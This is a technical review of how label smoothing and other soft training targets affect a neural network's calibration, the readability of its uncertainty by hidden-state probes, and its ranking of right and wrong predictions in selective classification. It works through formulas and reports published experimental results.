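# How soft training targets affect the readability of a model's internal uncertainty

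## Soft targets, probes and two ways to judge confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of answers. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from examples. Each example comes with a training target, which specifies how much probability the network should give each answer. A hard target puts all the probability on one answer, such as cat, while a soft target spreads it over several, such as 0.9 on cat and 0.1 on dog. Language models learn in much the same way, but the possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

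Suppose two classifiers, one trained on hard targets and the other on soft ones, give the same answers to 10,000 test photographs and so make the same mistakes. An observer who can inspect the internal activations of both wants to know which answers to distrust. Because the two are equally accurate, their accuracy doesn't show which one's mistakes the observer could identify more reliably. This matters in practice because, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a model that cannot predict correctly should somehow signal that. Either result is plausible. Soft targets that record real ambiguity give the network information about uncertainty that hard targets leave out, but targets softened the same way for every example teach it to be less confident everywhere, which might blur the difference between easy and hard cases.

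### From hidden state to probability

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns the vector of numbers it receives into another vector, and the vector at a given layer is a hidden state. A language model has one for every layer and every token. The penultimate layer is the last one before the network scores the answers. Write h for its hidden state. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each answer, z = Wh + b, which produces one raw score, or logit, per answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

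pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the answer with the largest probability, and that probability usually serves as its confidence.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ, where t is the target. With a hard target, only the term for the labelled answer is nonzero, so the loss is −log p for that answer. This loss keeps falling toward zero, without reaching it, as the gap between the labelled answer's logit and the others grows. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) traced part of the overconfidence of large networks to the fact that a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident.

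With a soft target, the loss is smallest at a finite gap between the logits. The minimum occurs when the predicted probabilities p equal the target t, so with two answers and a target of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal gap is ln 9, about 2.2, and a wider gap increases the loss. The logits are a linear function of the hidden state h, so training that adjusts the gap also affects the hidden states.

### Four kinds of soft target

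Label smoothing mixes each hard target with a uniform distribution over the answers, in a fixed proportion. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels. Distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. Training on human votes uses the share of annotators who chose each answer as the target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to images and to texts on which people disagree.

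Whether the softening depends on the example matters most for reading uncertainty. For example, everyone might call a sharp photograph a cat, while six people in ten call a blurred one a cat and the other four call it a dog. If label smoothing spreads a tenth of the probability equally among cat, dog and fox, both photographs get the same target of about 0.93 for cat and 0.03 for each of the others. Targets based on human votes would be 1.0 for cat on the sharp photograph, and 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog on the blurred one. The smoothed targets are softer than hard ones but add no information about either picture. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes label smoothing as encouragement to be less confident on all examples.

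Distillation normally carries information about the particular example, because a teacher's probabilities differ from one photograph to the next. How much of that information remains depends on the temperature, a number by which engineers often divide the teacher's logits to soften its outputs further. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) shows that as the temperature grows without limit, the teacher's contribution becomes uniform, leaving ordinary label smoothing.

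Mixup is harder to place because a target can be specific to its example and still misdescribe it. Mixup's target records the proportions in which two photographs were blended, but not how ambiguous each one was. People don't seem to label blended images by those proportions, according to earlier evidence cited in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, people relabelled digits that a generative model had deliberately made ambiguous. The most popular human answer differed from the original label for about a third of those images, compared with about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits.

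It also matters what kind of uncertainty a target describes. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) separates data uncertainty, which comes from the example (a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify), from model uncertainty, which comes from shortcomings in the network or its training. Human votes provide information about data uncertainty. Whether the network's answer is right depends on both kinds, because a network can also fail on a photograph that every person finds easy. A network could therefore reproduce human doubt faithfully and still give an observer little help in spotting the network's own mistakes.

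### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy. Of 100 answers given 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To measure departures from this, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the n answers:

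ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

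A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help an observer find its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC compares the confidence of each of the 80 right answers with that of each of the 20 wrong ones. All 1,600 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

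A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If the same model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence of 98.8% exceeds its accuracy by almost 19 points. Real systems can show a milder form of this mismatch. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), two confidence scores for the same forecasts had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, but one had twice the ECE of the other.

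ECE uses only the probability of the top answer, so Pavlovic and colleagues consider it unsuitable wherever people legitimately disagree. Pooling datasets can also make ECE misleadingly low, because overconfidence on one dataset can cancel underconfidence on another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) rescaled the confidence scores of two language models. This lowered the ECE over all their datasets together, but within individual datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

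Poor calibration is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T, chosen on held-out data. In the example above, T = 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of cat drops from 0.67 to 0.51. Cat is still the prediction because dividing by a positive number and applying the softmax both preserve the order of the logits. For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network that sorts small images into 100 classes from 16.5% to 1.3%.

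This matters when comparing models trained on different targets, since soft targets shift the scale of a network's confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats the confidence scale more generally as a confounder that can hide real differences in calibration between models, and uses temperature scaling to remove it. Temperature scaling can also affect discrimination. It preserves the ranking of examples by confidence when there are two possible answers, but with three or more, two examples can swap places, because a higher temperature lowers confidence more for an answer with many weak rivals than for an answer with one strong rival.

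### Three places to read uncertainty

An observer can look for a model's uncertainty in its hidden states, its output probabilities or, if it is a language model, its stated confidence, which is the number or phrase it writes in its answer. One of these may be informative even when another is not. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, measured all three on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, with 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence on almost 98% of them. The AUROC was 0.554 (barely above chance) for stated confidence, 0.701 for the spread of the output probabilities at the first token, and 0.805 for a probe on the last layer's hidden states.

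A probe is a small model fitted to predict something from hidden states while the main model stays frozen. To build one for correctness, a researcher runs the main model on questions with known answers and marks each response 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For each response the researcher also records the hidden state at a chosen layer and, in a language model, at a chosen token. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant c such that

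q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

comes as close as possible to the marks, again by minimising cross-entropy, usually with a penalty on large weights. The number q is the probe's estimate that the answer is right. The test uses questions that played no part in the fitting, and the AUROC on those questions is a measure of readability.

The choice of layer and token greatly affects how well a probe performs. Cacioli's probes ranged from 0.619 at the first layer to 0.837 in the middle of the network. A researcher who tries many positions and reports the best test score will therefore overstate readability. Choosing the position on separate data avoids this. Linear probes can also miss information in the hidden states. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that small non-linear probes beat linear ones by roughly 0.05 to 0.10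 AUROC on the dataset used for training.

A linear probe on the penultimate layer, h, may do worse than the output probabilities, even though the network computes those probabilities from h. The confidence of the top answer is a non-linear function of h, and a linear probe cannot always reproduce it, so we need to measure which does better.

### Three controls on a probe

A natural baseline for a probe is the model's own output probabilities on the same answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of what the probe detected was also available from the output, since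 the gap between the model's logits for YES and NO reached 0.887 without any fitting. The probe added 0.076 to that score, and only 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

The probe's lead also shrinks in other studies when the competing predictor has more information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and the text of the question and answer. Adding the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised AUROC by 0.004 on recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, since the identifier produced by the study's other model was enough to predict that model's errors at 0.98. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a text-only classifier reached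 0.78 and the probe reached 0.81. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy gain over prompt features of about three percentage points or less, which is within the noise.

If soft training makes the output probabilities worse but leaves the hidden states unchanged, the probe's lead over the output probabilities grows even though nothing inside the network has improved. A study therefore needs to report the scores of both the probe and the output probabilities, not just the difference.

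Calibration needs a stricter comparison, because the probe was fitted to correctness labels and the raw output probabilities were not. Logistic regression with a free constant makes the average of q equal the share of right answers in the data used for fitting, so the probe is calibrated on that data, at least on average. A fair comparison uses an output score recalibrated on the same labels. Platt scaling does this by running logistic regression on the output score alone instead of the whole hidden state. Even a little fitting can make a large difference. In Villuri and colleagues' test, one fitted threshold on the logit gap raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. If a probe has a lower ECE than the raw outputs but not than the recalibrated ones, its advantage came from the labels. Platt scaling normally doesn't change the ranking of answers, so it doesn't affect any lead the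 probe has in AUROC.

"By construction" also has limits, since it holds only for the data used to fit the probe. A probe with thousands of weights and few examples can fit those data too closely and become overconfident on new ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes ranked medical statements well but had a mean ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling reduced only to 0.135.

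Finally, a probe needs to be tested on a new data distribution, because it may have learned patterns specific to one dataset, such as wrong answers being longer. Bhandari and colleagues trained a conventional probe to distinguish right from wrong answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. With a small Gemma model, it scored 0.769 on held-out TriviaQA questions, 0.654 on HaluEval and 0.541 on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. They then removed length and phrasing as clues by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer, in equal numbers, and training the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. The score on TriviaQA fell slightly to 0.759, but the scores on HaluEval and PopQA rose to 0.745 and 0.653, so the conventional probe had evidently learned some patterns specific to TriviaQA.

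Studies still disagree about how much worse probes perform on new kinds of data. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, predicted when a model's verdict on a program was right. For one model, a probe on a specially selected part of the hidden state beat output confidence by 0.11 AUROC, and by 0.09 when the programming language changed. The advantage was not consistent for a second model, or when the benchmark changed. *DRIFT* (2026) reports more encouraging results: a hidden-state detector trained on one of four question sets mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on the others when it had both question and answer. Calibration may transfer less well than ranking. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on factual questions kept its ranking on a set of mathematics problems, but its probability scale did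 not carry over.

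## What label smoothing does to a classifier's last hidden layer

Label smoothing is the easiest soft target to analyse, because one formula fixes every target before training begins. If there are K possible answers and the smoothing strength is a, the target for answer k is

tₖ = (1 − a)·yₖ + a/K

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for every other. The labelled answer gets 1 − a + a/K and each of the others gets a/K. With ten answers and a = 0.1, a common choice, that comes to 0.91 and 0.01.

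Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. At the minimum of the loss, where the predictions match the target, the labelled answer's logit therefore exceeds each of the others by

g = ln[(1 − a + a/K) / (a/K)]

At a = 0.1, this gap is ln 91 (about 4.5) for ten answers and ln 9,001 (about 9.1) for 1,000 answers. Some papers, such as *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), divide a among the wrong answers only, which makes the gap for ten answers about 4.4.

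Smoothing also makes the gap the same for every wrong answer. With a hard target on cat, the loss depends only on the total probability left for the other answers, not on how that total is split between, say, dog and lorry. The smoothed loss has a term for each wrong answer and reaches its minimum only when all the wrong answers are equally probable.

Smoothing also amounts to a penalty on the logits. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smoothed loss equals the hard-target loss plus the smoothing weight *a* times the amount by which the labelled answer's logit exceeds the average logit. The penalty applies even when the network gets a training example wrong, which affects how well its confidence separates errors from correct answers.

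### Templates and clusters

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) extended this reasoning from the logits to the hidden state h that produces them. They treated the final layer's weights for answer k as a template, wₖ, for that class. The squared distance between h and the template is

|h − wₖ|² = |h|² − 2wₖ·h + |wₖ|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class, and |wₖ|² is usually close to constant. The remaining term is minus twice the logit, ignoring the final layer's bias for each class. A higher logit means a shorter distance, and a logit gap of 4.5 means a difference of 9 in squared distance. Smoothing favours the same logit gap between the correct class and every wrong class, so it should pull each example close to its own class's template and leave it equally far from all the others.

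To check this in trained networks, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time, found the plane through their templates and projected the last hidden layer's states onto it. In a network trained with hard targets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the airplanes, automobiles and birds formed broad clusters. With a = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and formed a regular triangle. Beavers, dolphins and otters from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, showed the same pattern. Accuracy barely changed, going from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

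The information that label smoothing removes is clearest in the ImageNet projections, where Müller and colleagues plotted two similar dog breeds, the toy poodle and the miniature poodle, and a fish, the tench. With hard targets, the two breeds lay close together and the examples varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so the hidden state contained some measure of how much a given poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc, all about equally far from the tench template, and that measure was "virtually erased".

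Toy and miniature poodles remained hard to separate with both hard and smoothed targets, even on the training images. This matters for uncertainty because a network that misclassifies a toy poodle has probably labeled it a miniature poodle, and almost certainly not a tench (a fish). Smoothing may therefore remove similarities that have little to do with likely mistakes while keeping some that reflect them.

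*Label Smoothing++* (2025) confirms that label smoothing places class centres at equal distances from one another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Training with hard targets left some centres closer together than others.

### A better teacher with a worse student

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the logits lost, using mutual information, which measures how far knowing one quantity narrows down another. They took 300 photographs of airplanes and 300 of dogs from the CIFAR-10 training set, applied random crops and flips, and estimated how well the difference between the airplane and dog logits identified the photograph that produced it. The estimate could range from 0 to ln 600, about 6.4. It rose quickly early in training and then declined slowly, especially with smoothing. Late in training it stayed slightly above ln 2, about 0.7, the value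 at which the logit difference would identify the photograph's class and nothing else about it.

A student in distillation learns from the differences between a teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers, so this loss should make the student less accurate. Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. When label smoothing replaced dropout, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%.

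That experiment removed dropout and added smoothing at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of smoothing. In a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, students learned only from a teacher's outputs. The researchers varied how soft those outputs were, either by raising the temperature of a teacher trained on hard targets or by smoothing the labels used to train the teacher. Students of the hard-target teacher beat students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than those trained directly, and sometimes did worse, even though smoothing had made their teachers more accurate. Researchers have since disputed how widely this result holds.

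Smoothing also improved calibration in the same study, reducing the ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100, from 7.1% to 3.5% on ImageNet, and from 5.6% to 1.9% for an English-to-German translation model. A network can thus become better calibrated while its logits lose information about individual training examples. Temperature scaling of the hard-target networks reduced the ECE slightly more, to 2.1%, 2.2% and 1.8%, without changing the hidden states.

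The geometric argument fits the translation model less well. Its vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens but its hidden state has only 512 dimensions, too few for all the templates to be equally far apart. The model also predicted only about 80% of the training tokens correctly, whereas the image classifiers fitted their training data almost perfectly.

### Neural collapse

Hard targets also produce tight, evenly spaced clusters if training continues long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It has three main parts, which develop after a network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly:

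- Within each class, the penultimate hidden states converge on the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair. The cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), which for three classes gives 120 degrees and a regular triangle.
- Each class's template comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the overall mean.

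In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) compared how far networks collapse under hard and smoothed targets. They trained networks for 800 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, using a smoothing strength of 0.05 and no data augmentation. They measured convergence within classes by comparing the spread inside each class with the spread between class means. Smoothed networks collapsed faster and further on this measure. Their classes were also more evenly arranged, even when the two kinds of network had equally tight clusters.

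They also measured the ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Hard targets, before | Hard targets, after | Smoothed, before | Smoothed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13% | 1.41% | 3.78% | 1.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89% | 5.56% | 6.73% | 6.52% |
| STL-10 | 10.51% | 1.30% | 12.51% | 2.12% |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than hard targets on two of the three datasets. After scaling, hard targets gave the lower ECE on all three, though only by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

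Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute poor calibration to excessive collapse on the test data. If a misclassified photograph is represented close to the mean of the wrong class, the network is confident in its mistake, and dividing all the logits by one number cannot correct that without also lowering its confidence in right answers. They support this with a CIFAR-10 training run in which misclassified test images moved steadily closer to the means of the wrong classes and expected calibration error began to rise after epoch 350. But the learning rate also dropped at epoch 350, so the timing doesn't establish that collapse caused the rise.

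Their mathematical results suggest that smoothing and hard targets differ in degree. The proofs use a simplified model that treats the penultimate hidden states as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector at all. It assumes equally large classes, at least as many dimensions as classes, and a penalty on large weights and hidden states. Under these assumptions the loss has its minimum at complete collapse for both kinds of target, and the smoothing strength affects only the scale. The solution implies a logit gap of

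ln[K/(a + c) − K + 1]

where c grows with the penalty, provided a + c is below 1. With no penalty, c is zero and this equals the gap g derived above. With hard targets, a is zero and the penalty alone keeps the gap finite. Smoothing and the penalty thus have the same effect on the gap.

A further theorem shows that smoothing lowers the ratio of the greatest to the smallest curvature of the loss surface around the minimum, which normally lets training converge faster. In this model, hard targets and smoothed targets eventually produce the same arrangement, but smoothed targets produce it sooner. How much information a real network has lost may therefore depend on how long it was trained as well as on its targets.

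### Smaller hidden states

Smoothing also shortens the hidden-state vectors. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) measured the root mean square of the penultimate activations in networks trained on ImageNet. With smoothing, it fell from 0.62 to 0.29 in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and from 1.38 to 0.67 in Swin-T, a transformer. The hidden states also pointed more closely toward their class centre, the point where the loss for that class is lowest. The average cosine between hidden state and class centre rose from 0.27 to 0.32 in ResNet-50 and from 0.36 to 0.44 in Swin-T.

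Shorter vectors help explain the better calibration. Because the final layer's biases are usually close to zero, halving the length of h has nearly the same effect as halving every logit, which is temperature scaling with T = 2. To check that length has little effect on the predicted answer, Park and colleagues moved each hidden state toward zero in 100 equal steps. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the prediction first became wrong after 99.8 steps on average.

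Scaling all activations by the same factor should not make uncertainty harder to read, since a linear probe can compensate for halved activations by doubling its weights. But if the researcher penalises large probe weights without first rescaling the activations, the smoothed network's probe is penalised more because it needs larger weights, and it may score lower for that reason alone.

The lengths also shrank unevenly. Their standard deviation was 15% of the mean in the ResNet-50 trained on hard targets and 24% in the one trained with label smoothing. In Swin-T, the figure rose from 4% to 21%. Longer vectors go with higher confidence, so this variation might help a probe find mistakes, but the study does not relate length to correctness.

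### From training examples to a probe

Müller and colleagues estimated mutual information using the difference between two logits, not the whole hidden state, so their results do not show that smoothing makes a network's mistakes harder to detect from its hidden states. In ResNet-50, the penultimate layer has 2,048 dimensions, but the differences among the 1,000 logits depend on at most 999 of them. The remaining dimensions, at least 1,049, do not affect the network's probabilities, but a probe can read them. Neural collapse would shrink the variation in these dimensions too, but real networks don't collapse completely.

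The information loss also concerns training examples, but researchers test probes on new ones. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 projections, one class formed a very tight cluster in the training set but spread toward the centre in the validation set, covering what they describe as the full range of confidence. A probe could use that spread if the classifier were wrong more often on the examples near the centre.

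Zhou and colleagues' measurements qualify this point. They computed the average cosine distance between examples of the same class for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With hard targets, it was 0.311 on training data and 0.331 on validation data. With smoothing, it was 0.263 and 0.254. The smoothed clusters therefore did not spread out again on new images, and the gap between smoothed and hard-target distances was wider on validation data. The average covers every dimension of the hidden state, while the projections show only one plane, so both observations can be true.

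A wider spread does not always give more information about mistakes. Wrong answers are easy to identify when they are scattered around a tight cluster of right ones, but hard to identify when both are mixed throughout a broad cluster. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) give an example of harmful spread in *Memorization-Dilation*. They trained networks to separate two classes after corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. The more a network memorised the corrupted examples, the more its clusters spread on clean test data. Networks trained with label smoothing memorised less at the same level of corruption. Their test clusters were tighter, reflecting more consistent learning, and with few exceptions the networks were more accurate.

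### Using the hidden states for other tasks

Experiments that reuse a network's hidden states for new tasks come closer to testing readability, because they fit simple classifiers to frozen features. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine loss functions, then fitted linear classifiers to the penultimate features on other datasets. Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy at recognising car models from 60.3% to 54.8%. Accuracy fell less on food (74.6% to 72.7%) and CIFAR-100 (76.9% to 75.2%). It rose from 92.0% to 92.9% on pet breeds, and 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

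This exception fits another of their experiments, in which hard-target features did worst when used to relearn the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 held-out images. Smoothing appears to favour the distinctions named in the labels at the expense of others. Predicting whether an answer is right falls between these two kinds of distinction, because it concerns the original classes but also depends on differences among examples that the network assigns to the same class.

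Kornblith and colleagues compared representations throughout ResNet-50 and found consistent differences between losses only in about the last third of the network. A probe on a middle layer may therefore avoid much of smoothing's effect on the penultimate layer. When they retrained the whole network on each new task, average accuracy was 86.2% after hard-target training and 86.3% after smoothing.

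Kornblith and colleagues linked poor transfer to class separation, which they define as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall. Smoothing raised separation from 0.349 to 0.420, and across the losses, higher separation was associated with lower transfer accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' results complicate that explanation. They compared smoothing with a penalty on the size of all logits and with MaxSup, their own method, which penalises the highest logit instead of the labelled one. The table shows distance and separation on ImageNet validation images and, in the last column, the accuracy of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10.

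| Training method | Distance within classes | Class separation | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
| Logit penalty | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |

Neither geometric measure ranks the four methods in the same order as accuracy. The logit penalty keeps more variation within classes than MaxSup but transfers much worse, and MaxSup separates the classes more than smoothing does but transfers much better. If such measures cannot reliably predict how well a linear classifier recovers class labels, they are weak evidence about how well a probe would recover whether a prediction is correct. The size of smoothing's effect is also uncertain, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 in Kornblith and colleagues' experiment, compared with 6.8 here.

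Tight clusters can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored each input by the distance from its hidden states to those of the nearest training example, averaged over several layers. Smoothing moved both familiar and unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data, but moved the familiar ones more. Smoothing improved the AUROC in 26 of 31 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar one. For a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.855. These results come from small networks with only a few layers.

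Lee and Cheon (2020) found the opposite in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, using a larger network and a detection method based on output predictions. Detection worsened at every smoothing strength they tried, and stronger smoothing did more damage, even where it improved the ECE. The two studies would be consistent if smoothing made the outputs less informative about unfamiliar inputs but made distances between hidden states more informative. They don't establish this, because they used different networks.

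The effect of label smoothing also depends on the training loss. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied losses that fix the length of each feature vector, pull it toward others of its class and spread the vectors apart. It proved that smoothing affects only the pull toward an example's own class, which weakens as smoothing increases. Its method therefore smoothed heavily when an example was far from other classes and lightly when it was close to one. This made the clusters more compact and improved the detection of unknown classes in most tests, with gains of up to 4.7% in AUROC and accuracy.

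## How label smoothing changes the ranking of right and wrong predictions

In selective classification, the operator of a classifier accepts every answer whose confidence reaches a set threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Suppose a classifier makes 2,000 mistakes on 10,000 photographs. If the operator accepts the 6,000 most confident answers and 120 of those are wrong, coverage is 60% and risk is 2%.

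At full coverage, risk equals the ordinary error rate. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage and should reduce risk, because the rejected answers should be wrong more often than the accepted ones. The area under the curve of risk against coverage, or AURC, summarises performance over all thresholds, and lower is better. Both the AURC and the AUROC depend on the order of the confidence scores and not on their size, so halving every score changes neither. The AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which the AUROC does not.

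Some very accurate classifiers are bad at giving their right predictions higher confidence than their wrong ones. Cattelan and Silva (2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. ViT-L/16 had an error rate of 2% on the 61.9% of predictions it was most confident in. EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate stayed at 5% or more at every confidence threshold, and when few predictions were left, raising the threshold further increased it. Xia and colleagues later found label smoothing in the public training code for the EfficientNet-V2 family.

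### Why the order should survive

Label smoothing lowers the top probabilities in the targets but keeps them in the same order, so it isn't obvious why it would change the ranking of predictions. Let t be the true probabilities of the labels for a given input. For a blurred photograph, these might be 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The smoothed target, averaged over the labels that such inputs receive, is (1 − a)t + a/K, where a is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of possible labels. With K = 1,000 and a = 0.1, a top probability of 0.95 becomes 0.855, and one of 0.40 becomes 0.360.

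A network that matched these targets perfectly would therefore rank its answers as well as one that matched the true probabilities, and no other ranking could give a lower risk at the same coverage. Any damage to the ranking must come from inputs the network fits imperfectly.

### The suppression gradient

Xia and colleagues looked for the damage in the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. Training moves a logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the logit. For ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for answer k is the predicted probability minus the true one:

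pₖ − tₖ

With smoothing, it is

pₖ − (1 − a)tₖ − a/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part that smoothing adds, which Xia and colleagues call the suppression gradient:

a·tₖ − a/K

For the answer that the network predicts, tₖ is the probability that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. Smoothing therefore adds the following to the gradient of the largest logit:

a(1 − P_error) − a/K

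Suppose again that a = 0.1 and K = 1,000. If a prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, smoothing adds 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.0001, or about 0.095, to the downward push on the largest logit. If it has a 60% chance of being wrong, smoothing adds about 0.040. Smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down more than twice as hard when the prediction is probably right. The 0.0001 is a/K, which is the same for every logit and so has no effect on the softmax probabilities.

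Suppose the network gives both predictions a confidence of 0.80 partway through training. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the safer prediction is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, which raises its logit, and the gradient for the riskier one is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, which lowers its logit. Smoothing changes these gradients to about −0.055 and 0.440. Training still moves the two predictions apart, but the difference between the gradients shrinks by a tenth, from 0.55 to 0.495. Compared with hard-target training, this leaves the likely mistake too confident relative to the likely success.

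This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. The reduction always equals a, and a network that kept training until it fitted every input would still reach the right order. The gradients are also computed on training examples, whereas selective classification is applied to new ones, so only experiments can show how much the ranking worsens in real networks.

The same imbalance appears for a single training label. When the network's prediction matches the label, smoothing adds a − a/K to the gradient of the largest logit, or 0.0999 in this example. When the prediction is wrong, it adds −0.0001. Zhou and colleagues also point out that when the prediction is wrong, smoothing pushes down the logit of the labelled answer, which widens the gap to the wrong answer above it. They separated this part of the penalty from the part that restrains the labelled answer relative to lower-scoring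 ones, and trained a small transformer on ImageNet with each. Accuracy was 74.2% with hard targets, 75.9% with full smoothing, 76.0% with only the restraining part, and 73.6% with only the part that widens the gap. These results support the account of what happens to misclassified training examples, but they measure accuracy, so they don't show that this effect damages the ranking.

### Varying only the smoothing

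To test the ranking directly, Xia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet, and DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset where the network must classify every pixel. They changed only the smoothing strength between runs and left out mixup and similar methods, which also alter the labels and would have obscured the effect. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 validation images for tuning and the other 40,000 to measure risk and coverage, with the top softmax probability as the confidence score.

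Smoothing sometimes gave a slightly lower error rate at full coverage. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon had higher risk than those trained on hard targets, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. At a required risk of 1% on ImageNet, all the smoothed networks had coverage close to zero. In one Cityscapes scene, both versions of DeepLabV3+ misclassified part of a pavement as road. The version trained on hard targets ranked those pixels as uncertain, while the smoothed version ranked them among its most confident predictions.

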